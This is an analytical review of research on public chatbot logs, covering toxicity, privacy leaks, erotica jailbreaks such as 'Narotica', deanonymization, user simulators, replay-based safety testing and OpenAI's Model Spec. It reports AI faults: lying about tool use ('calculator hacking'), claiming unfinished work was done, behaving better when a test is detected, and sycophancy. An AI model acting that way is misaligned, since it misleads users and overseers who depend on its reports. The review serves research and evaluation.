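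Schneider and colleagues read 500 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which at least one message had scored 0.25 or more on OpenAI's tool. They found the highest-scoring message in each and worked out what had led to it:

- **Demanded.** The user asked for something toxic, such as a speech by Hitler about Jews, and any answer that followed the instruction had to be toxic.
- **Provoked.** The user invited a toxic answer but didn't require one, for example by telling the model to play a pirate who was allowed to insult people.
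- **Hinted.** A user wanted funny names for a newsreel company covering the Battle of Midway, and the model suggested "Sink the Japanese".
- **Emotional reaction.** The user swore at the model after a refusal or a poor answer.
- **Voluntary.** Nothing earlier in the conversation prompted the message. This was usually the user's opening request, and only rarely a reply from the model.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that people are the main source of toxicity, both in what they write and in what they ask for. That is convincing for this sample, but a user who "introduces toxicity" may only have asked for an erotic story, which harms nobody if an adult wanted to read it. The researchers also read only flagged conversations, so they can't say how often a model turns offensive in an ordinary one.

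They disagreed with the moderation tool in 8% of the conversations. In 4.6% it was plainly wrong. For example, it flagged a programmer who asked "how can I remove these children?" about elements of a web page. In the other 3.4%, the message was offensive only in some contexts. They also noticed harmful messages that the tool missed, which matter much more than these false alarms. The tool gave a score of 0 to a request for graphic sexual content about a 13-year-old, but 0.36 to a question about an adult film actress.

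Models may start more of this content on sites built for roleplay. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied descriptions of characters on Character.AI and 2,078 Reddit posts by its users. Some users complained that the chatbots had made a scene more sexual or violent than they wanted, while many others complained that there was too little sex or violence. The posts can't be used to estimate how common either experience is, but they show that users can disagree about whether the same reply is welcome, which a moderation score can't capture.

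### Private facts in ordinary tasks

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) looked for private material in 5,000 English WildChat conversations, one per IP address. GPT-4 sorted these into 21 tasks, such as translation, code editing and personal advice. It also labelled sensitive topics, including sex, health, money, relationships, job and visa applications, and personal habits. The researchers checked 20 conversations for each label and dropped the least reliable labels. The remaining topic labels were right 87% of the time on average. The researchers also used a Microsoft tool to search for identifying details such as names and email addresses.

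More than 70% of the conversations contained an identifying detail, even though WildChat's makers had already used software to remove such details. Almost 15% mentioned something sensitive that this kind of software doesn't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for a very small dose. The question contains no name or address, but it could still cause trouble for the user if an employer saw it.

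The 70% figure greatly overstates the share of people who confided something. Most of the details the tool flagged were names of people and organisations, and it can't tell a user's colleague from a character in a story. It also mistook bits of code for web addresses. None of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers was one, but most were access tokens for online services, which people also need to keep secret. One supposed passport number was real.

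Mireshghallah and colleagues stress that identifying details turned up in unexpected tasks, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Both figures are below the overall 70%, but they are notable because the user isn't confiding in the chatbot. Someone who pastes in a business email to have it translated passes on the sender's name and affairs without thinking of it as telling anyone. One WildChat prompt was a recommendation letter that gave a student's marks.

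*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small user study, suggests that people can share private details with chatbots without thinking about them. Eight of ten participants showed no sign of considering the sensitive details in their material while they worked on a task with a chatbot, and they shared most of them. When a panel beside the chat flagged such details, participants anonymised them but made little effort to protect details it had not flagged.

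Later studies of ChatGPT logs also found a lot of personal information, most of it fairly mundane. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a model to search for personal information in 1.24 million messages donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The model flagged 34.5% of the messages.

| Kind of information | Share of flagged messages |
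|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% |
| Mental state, personality and mood | 11.6% |
| Location and mobility | 11.0% |
| Physical health | 3.9% |
| Account credentials | 1.9% |
| Sexual and dating activities | 1.7% |
| Mental health | 1.4% |
| Criminal records | 0.4% |

People would tell a new colleague much of what is in the top rows. The model also seems to have flagged more than it was told to. It was told to find direct statements about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, but the matching categories make up only about 11% of what it flagged. Users didn't become noticeably more open over time. On average, 52% of a person's flagged messages came in the first half of their history.

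*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. About the same share of conversations in the Rutgers panel touched on health in any way, so the paper's classifier may also overcount. About 8% of the health disclosures, or under 2% of all conversations, concerned stigmatised conditions such as sexually transmitted infections or substance use.

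People seem to have a reasonable idea of which kinds of personal data they share with chatbots. *PrivacySIM* (2026) draws on a survey of 277 chatbot users, who said they seldom shared personal data. They reported sharing information about work and education most often, and rarely about passwords, criminal records, religion or politics. These topics rank in much the same order in the donated messages. It is harder to judge whether people underestimate how often they share such information, because "rarely" on a questionnaire doesn't correspond to any particular proportion of messages.

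### Erotic stories and who asks for them

According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, a model labelled 27% of the fiction requests in WildChat's first release as sexually explicit. In a hand-labelled sample, 16% of the model's "explicit" labels were wrong, but it missed 31% of the conversations that people considered explicit. Correcting for both errors would raise the share to about a third, although that correction is based on only a few dozen explicit conversations.

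Fiction also accounts for 71% of the English conversations labelled toxic in WildChat (67,744 of 94,870). The model labelled at least 15,000 of those stories as not sexually explicit, so the moderation tools probably flagged them for violence or insults between characters.

The few users who produced most of the fiction may well have produced most of the erotica, but the paper gives no separate figure for erotica. Zhao and colleagues provide partial evidence by counting jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. Many users had copied theirs from the internet. One called "Narotica", which tells the model to write explicit stories without warnings, appeared 3,903 times from 211 addresses, an average of about 18 times per address. Together with two similar prompts, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan, it appeared 6,470 times from fewer than 600 of the log's roughly 205,000 addresses.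 At least one moderation tool flagged between 62% and 68% of the replies to each of these prompts, so they usually worked.

Erotica is probably common outside WildChat too, although *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention it. The paper suggests that the companies may have included it in a broader category such as content creation.

### Why people type such things to a chatbot

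People might send chatbots sexual, toxic or private content because a chatbot won't judge them, because the services that produced the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M logs were free and anonymous, or because they wanted to see what a model would refuse. These explanations fit different parts of the evidence.

Much of the personal information in the logs is there because the task required it, as when someone mentions their job while asking for help with a CV. Less fear of judgement could explain why people ask a chatbot about an infection they would hide from a friend, but Mireshghallah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disclosed about as much about themselves to a chatbot as to another person.

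People can also use a search engine without being judged, and their searches seem to reveal about as much about them as their chatbot messages do. Zaman and Garimella had a model guess six traits of 212 Indian users, separately from their ChatGPT messages and from their Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT messages gave the best guesses for age, education and voting preference, while searches gave the best guesses for gender, religion and income. The study measures what a stranger could infer rather than what people chose to disclose, and with 212 people the smaller differences could be due to chance.

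For erotica, the closest comparison is with anonymous websites rather than conversation, since few people would describe to a friend the exact sexual story they want. People wrote and read sexual fan fiction on sites such as Archive of Our Own long before ChatGPT, often under pseudonyms. Readers there use tags to find the exact characters and acts they want, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that a detailed prompt serves the same purpose.

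Anonymous access best explains why WildChat contains so much erotica. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user turns there and only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had published themselves. Part of that gap exists because people don't publish their erotic stories, but LMSYS-Chat-1M, which also required no account, had a rate nearly 20 times ShareGPT's. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that people may have used WildChat for forbidden requests because OpenAI couldn't ban them personally there.

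Some prompts were surely attempts to test limits, especially on the LMSYS site, where people went to compare models. But that doesn't explain the heavy users well. Someone curious whether "Narotica" works will know after one or two attempts, so someone who uses it 18 times presumably wants the stories. Running the same moderation tools on donated histories from people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts would be a better test of all three explanations.

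### What published logs give away

After these precautions, Zhao and colleagues concluded that nobody could feasibly trace a WildChat conversation back to an individual. That now looks too optimistic, because conversations from the same address can be grouped. If the software left identifying details in a CV, someone could use them to link a name to every erotic story and medical question from that address.

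Language models are now good at working out who wrote a text, even when it contains no names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a model internet access and pseudonymous text from users of the forum Hacker News and from people interviewed by Anthropic's AI interviewer. The model identified people with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

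Chatbot prompts are harder to trace because they are short. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* tested whether an AI company could match anonymous WildChat conversations to users whose earlier conversations it already had. The company could correctly match at least one conversation for up to about 10% of those users, if it accepted mistaking 10% of people it had never seen before for known users. Among a few dozen programmers using coding agents, the rate was 50% to 75%. Software that rewrote the prompts to disguise who wrote them made almost no difference.

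Removing personal statements doesn't hide what kind of person the user is, either. After Zaman and Garimella removed every message that a model had flagged for stating something like age or religion, the same model could still infer the user's country (F1 of 0.86) and gender (0.76), though it was much worse at age (0.51). Its mistakes were systematic. It took half of the women for men, often because they wrote about technical subjects, and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Such a profile can therefore harm people whether or not it is accurate.

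WildChat's users agreed to publication, but many did so in 2023, when identifying somebody from a few prompts took far more effort than it does now. The people named in their emails and recommendation letters did not agree. However, *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) argues that without logs like WildChat, only the companies that run chatbots would know how people use them, including for potentially addictive purposes such as story generation.

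Sensitive conversations can still be removed from a log after publication, though not from copies people have already downloaded. Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples they had found, and the maintainers took steps to remove them. The maintainers have also deleted some users' conversations on request. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* requires other researchers to fetch the conversations it studied from the official log, so their copies leave out anything already deleted there.

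## What the logs imply for training, testing and deploying models

Customers write less politely to chatbots than to human staff. This difference is a reason to train a company's chatbot on blunter messages only if politeness affects how well the chatbot understands people. Most practical advice based on chat logs depends on a further assumption like this one, and researchers have tested only some of these assumptions.

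### Training on the style people use

To test this premise, Zhang and Yu trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 13,000 opening messages that customers had sent to human agents. The model's task was to pick each customer's intent from a fixed list. They then tested it on 1,357 messages that customers had sent to a chatbot. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite the training messages in a terse style and a formal one. In the terse version, a polite two-sentence request for help with a trip became "paris next month. flights hotels?"

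Training only on the terse rewrites lowered accuracy by 2.6% compared with training on the original messages, and training only on the formal ones lowered it by 1.8%. Training on all three sets together raised it by 2.9%, the only change Zhang and Yu mark as statistically significant. These are relative changes, so if the model trained on the original messages was right 80% of the time, the one trained on all three sets was right about 82.3% of the time, or on 31 more messages.

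The terse rewrites were meant to resemble messages people send to chatbots, but they exaggerated the style. The table compares each kind of message with the originals sent to people.

| | Real messages to the chatbot | Terse rewrites | Formal rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | −12.7% | −18.7% | +67.5% |
| Grammar | −5.0% | −15.8% | +56.9% |
| Variety of vocabulary | −1.4% | −12.8% | +47.7% |

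The rewrites were often fragments, and training a model only on fragments leaves out the full sentences that many customers still write. Zhang and Yu blame the narrow range of styles and conclude that training on a wider range helps.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The combined set pooled the other three, so it was about three times as large. An equal mix would also have been only about 16% more polite than the originals, but the paper reports 44.5% for the combined set, which is possible only if at least two-thirds of the messages were formal rewrites. Either the mix was very uneven or the figures contain an error. A fairer test would keep the number of messages the same and vary only the styles. It would also include a model trained on real chatbot messages, which a company can collect once its chatbot is running.

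Zhang and Yu also tried changing the customers' messages instead of the model. Claude rewrote any message that scored 2 or less out of 5 for politeness, grammar or vocabulary, so that it read more like a message to a person. Accuracy fell by 1.9%. Zhang and Yu suspect that rewriting removed clues to what the customer wanted. For example, "charged twice cancel" could be a request to cancel the order or just the second payment, and Claude would have to choose one to write a fluent sentence before the classifier sees it.

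### Simulated users

Developers can't ask thousands of people to try every version of a chatbot, so they often have another model play the user. This is useful only if the simulated user behaves enough like a real one.

*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gave nine open models the first prompt and reply from each of 2,000 English WildChat conversations. Each model had to write the user's next message, or stop if it predicted that the user would have stopped. The study tried 46 sets of instructions, compared the results with the real messages on vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style, and found a poor match for every model.

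Part of the reason is that a stranger's next message is hard to predict, even for people. Twelve people who tried the same task did no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning or style. The people did better on grammar and on judging when a user would leave. The models continued the conversation in 87% to 99% of cases.

The models imitated the real user most closely when the user's first message was long, polite and free of typing errors. They also did better with stories than with programming. A simulated user of this kind is therefore least realistic for the short, blunt requests that are common in chat logs.

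Newer simulators learn directly from the logs. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) briefly summarized what the user wanted in each of 384,336 WildChat conversations, then trained models to write the user's side. Training worked better when it started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, than from a chatbot model, probably because a chatbot model has already learned to be thorough and helpful, which users often aren't.

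*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compared simulators that had trained on logs with ordinary models that had only been told how to behave.

| WildChat user | Turns | Words per turn | Words in longest turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 4.3 | 113 | 252 |
| Model told a persona and goal | 7.9 | 75 | 150 |
| Model told a scenario | 8.6 | 68 | 146 |
| Trained on logs, no description of the user | 3.6 | 86 | 137 |
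| Trained on logs, given a profile of the user | 5.2 | 95 | 182 |

Training made the simulated conversations much closer in length to real ones. But even the best of these simulators wrote shorter turns than real users, whose averages presumably include a lot of pasted documents. Real users combine very short instructions with very long material, and a simulator that writes a tidy paragraph every time reproduces neither.

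*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) adds a step in which the simulator writes down what the user thinks of the last answer before writing the user's message. This could help it imitate people who are annoyed but don't say so. But WildChat doesn't record what users thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the opinions for the training data. The simulator therefore learns Gemini's guesses, which may be wrong when users revealed the least about what they thought.

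Testing with simulated users who are polite, articulate and patient can favour the wrong chatbot. For example, a chatbot might ask three questions, one at a time, before it answers. If 1.4% of simulated users leave after each question, 96% will get an answer. If one in five real users leaves after each question, only 51% will (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The chatbot would score well in the simulated test for its careful questions, even though about half of its real users would leave before getting an answer.

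Tests of the simulators themselves can have the same gap. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulators with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, covering 16 subjects from nutrition to job applications. It includes only conversations in which the user took at least four turns to complete one task. This restriction suits research on long conversations, but it leaves out everyone who gave up after the first answer.

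Developers also use simulated users to train chatbots, which may then learn to please one particular simulator. To guard against this, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* trains chatbots with a simulator based on WildChat's first release and tests them with another based on later conversations. This shows whether the training carries over to a different period and different chatbots. Both simulators could still share faults, such as too much patience, so a developer would eventually need to check the result with people.

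### Testing on real conversations

Developers can test a new model on messages that real people have already sent, instead of simulating users. This assumes that the new model's users will write much as the previous model's did. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this approach at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to check that reply for faults such as sexual content or lying about tool use. They used the share of replies with each fault to forecast how often it would occur after release.

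Developers usually test a model on difficult prompts that have caused trouble before, but they can also replay ordinary conversations with it. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on faults whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

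The method was less good at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it beat the assumption that rates would stay the same for only 11 of 20 faults, and it was no better on average. It did better on the faults that changed most, beating that assumption for 8 of 11. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the real ChatGPT, not from changes in what users wrote.

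Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to detect. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use the public conversations in WildChat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then used the rates of 19 faults in those replies to forecast the rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. They can therefore separate common faults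 from rare ones, but can't show whether a fault affects one conversation in 1,000 or one in 3,000.

It is encouraging that WildChat works at all, given its old conversations and unusual users. But for six faults connected with tools and long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that wasn't done, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. People rarely gave chatbots such tasks in 2023, so researchers who want to test AI agents will need newer logs.

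Replaying conversations also tests only one new reply, because the user's next message in the log responded to the old reply and may make no sense after the new one. To test more replies, developers have to go back to simulating the user. Williams and colleagues tried this in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

Some faults, however, don't show in a single reply. A tutor that skips the third of five steps may still give a good answer each time, and a model that abandons a correct answer after two objections looks fine until the second. Judging whole conversations catches such faults, but the results must be adjusted for conversation length. If each reply has a 5% chance of containing a fault, 14% of conversations with three replies will contain one, compared with 64% of those with 20. Without an adjustment, a chatbot that people talk to for longer would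 look worse than one with the same fault rate that they soon leave. It therefore makes sense to use single replies to estimate how common known faults are, and whole conversations to find faults that build up.

Developers can't learn much about very rare disasters from any sample of ordinary conversations. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test on one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Developers still need to test for such failures with difficult, invented prompts.

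### Learning from what users do next

A developer can use a user's next message to judge the previous answer. If someone asks for a summary and then writes "too long, just the dates", a model that annotates the logs can label that message as a correction. The first answer then gets a low score in training. If the user accepts the second answer, the developer can also pair the two answers and train the chatbot to prefer the second.

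This assumes that the second answer would have been a better reply to the original prompt, which may not be true because the model wrote it after learning that the user wanted dates. Training on many such pairs could teach the model to give everyone dates. In such cases, it may be better to teach the model to ask what the summary is for, or to start with something short.

The absence of a complaint is a less reliable training signal than a correction. Potts and Sudhof's labels suggest that more than half of the WildChat conversations without any sign of a problem had failed. Suppose 1,000 people ask a hard question. A confident wrong answer might draw complaints only from the 50 who recognize the error, while an honest "I'm not sure" might draw complaints from 100. A model trained to avoid complaints would learn to give the wrong answer.

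Users' approval can be misleading in the same way. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the closest we have to a direct test, although their ratings were only one of several possible causes of the model's sycophancy.

Users also differ in how they react. Someone who habitually writes "thanks" will seem satisfied with almost anything, while someone who types only commands will never seem pleased. Comparing each person's reactions with their own usual behaviour would correct for some of this difference, and limiting how much each person contributes would stop a few heavy users from shaping the model for everyone. To catch mistakes that users don't notice, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the user's reaction, such as running the code or looking up the source.

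### When a teacher's design meets a student

Many companies and schools now build chatbots by writing instructions for an existing model. The writers have to imagine how conversations will go, and Liu and colleagues show that the real conversations can differ greatly from what they imagined. Their EduWild collection covers 217 chatbots that 85 college educators built, and the instructions for each, though only 35 of the chatbots reached their intended users.

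The instructions for those 35 were long and often described a sequence of steps, but users sent very short messages and typically left after 3.2 minutes. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check these users' conversations for 29 kinds of failure. Its labels closely matched those that two researchers had agreed on for 45 conversations (kappa 0.85).

The researchers then wrote additional instructions to address the six most common failures. Before each conversation, the model listed what the teacher wanted the student to do and kept that list in view throughout. It also introduced itself at the start. To test these changes, the researchers paid 200 American college students to talk to either the original or the modified version of one of the ten busiest chatbots.

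| Failure | Real users | Trial, original chatbot | Trial, modified chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips a required step | 53.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Doesn't explain its role | 33.4% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Gives too much information | 27.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asks too many questions at once | 21.1% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Breaks a limit the teacher set | 16.6% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Gives wrong information | 10.1% | 10.3% | 2.1% |
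| Gives the answer too early | 8.6% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

In conversations with real users, wrong information was far less common than skipped steps, so a test that checked only correctness would have missed most of the problems. The modified chatbots averaged 0.49 of the six targeted failures per conversation, down from 1.41. Pacing improved most, which suggests that a model can easily learn to say less and ask one thing at a time if told to.

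Skipped steps remained common, perhaps partly because a teacher's steps can take longer than the few minutes most students stay. If so, the teacher should shorten the list. The rise in answers given too early could be chance, since it amounts to about four more conversations in a group of 100. But a chatbot told to ask less might well explain too soon at times.

The trial also shows why paid testers can't fully replace real users. The students were playing a role, had to stay for at least three minutes, and could earn a bonus for engaging deeply. The original chatbots failed to explain their role in 6.9% of these conversations, compared with 33.4% in real use, although the figures also cover different sets of chatbots and weight them differently. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone learned more, so a chatbot that followed a bad lesson plan exactly would score well.

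### What OpenAI now asks of its models

Šekrst and Karlić found that chatbot users often leave out part of what they want. OpenAI's latest Model Spec covers such cases in more detail than earlier versions did. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI argues that models must understand people's intentions so they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

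*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec that criticises models for following instructions "only literally" or optimising for "immediate approval". The passage also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret sending it, but the user still decides whether to send it.

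This is a sensible answer for the angry email, where the request is clear and only its wisdom is in doubt. It helps less when a user pastes a page of code with no instruction, because any reply requires a guess about what the user wants. Under the Spec, according to Mowshowitz, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can and ask for clarification as needed. Covering two possibilities works if each takes a sentence, but longer answers produce the overload that EduWild's students experienced and are hard to distinguish from what Shaikh and colleagues counted as over-responses.

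A wrong guess also does more harm when the model can act. OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. Few people would word that request more carefully for a colleague, because a colleague would know not to delete everything. Terse prompts are safe with a chatbot that only writes text, and users may keep writing them for agents that can delete, send and buy things.

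A model can fill the gaps in a short prompt with information it already has about the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec has a new section on using earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. Under the Spec, models also should not take a side merely to please the user. Both rules are needed because the memory profiles that Jain and colleagues tested made three of five models more sycophantic. They are hard to apply together because a profile that shows how someone likes their reports formatted may also show how they vote.

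OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed style rules. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default manner as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The company now says the style should adapt to each person's preferences. But a blunt prompt is poor evidence that someone prefers blunt answers, because most people write bluntly to chatbots whatever kind of answer they want. Models would do better to rely on explicit requests, such as "shorter, please", than to copy the user's tone.

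Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's new Model Spec differs little from the old one in practice. He objects to the removal of passages about loving humanity and being curious, which he regards as more than matters of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Real prompts from chat logs could supply harder examples. OpenAI accepts that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the document is a better guide to how the company wants them to behave than to how they behave with users.

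### Whether a chatbot should converse more like a person

The main argument for more humanlike conversation is efficiency. People briefly check a doubtful point before going on, and they settle on short names for things, which GPT-5 seldom did with human partners in the tangram game. EduWild's chatbots improved when they gave students less to read and asked one question at a time, as a good human tutor would. Mitiaeva and Xiao found that people talking to each other and people using ChatGPT both adapted more to a partner that gave them some control over the conversation, but this doesn't show that the conversations went better.

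Users don't always want a conversation. Someone who types "to English" above a paragraph wants a translation, and even a person would be less helpful if they made small talk first. Users also often find it easier to correct a quick draft than to answer questions first. Seeming more human doesn't reliably please people either. Brandt and Wang's participants were less satisfied with a companion chatbot that kept adapting to their style.

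The more serious objection is that people may trust a humanlike chatbot too much. OpenAI treats some humanlike behaviour as a fault, and Sheahan and Carroll track "claiming real-world experiences" and "emotional reliance" as faults. A chatbot that says it loved a restaurant gives the user false evidence about the food because, unlike a friend who says the same thing, it has never eaten there.

A chatbot can be a better conversational partner without pretending to be a person. Remembering what the user calls a file, checking an ambiguous point and keeping an answer short are humanlike ways of managing a conversation, and none of them requires the chatbot to claim feelings or a past. The evidence favours imitating how people manage conversations much more than it favours making such claims.

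Asking users questions is a good conversational habit, but people in the smart-lock experiment checked answers less carefully after the assistant did this. A chatbot that asks questions could reduce this risk by listing the user's requirements beside its answer and marking any it hasn't met. Developers could test this by randomly giving real users versions with and without the questions, and with and without the list. They would need to count the mistakes users missed as well as ask how satisfied they were, because users may prefer the version whose answers they check least carefully.
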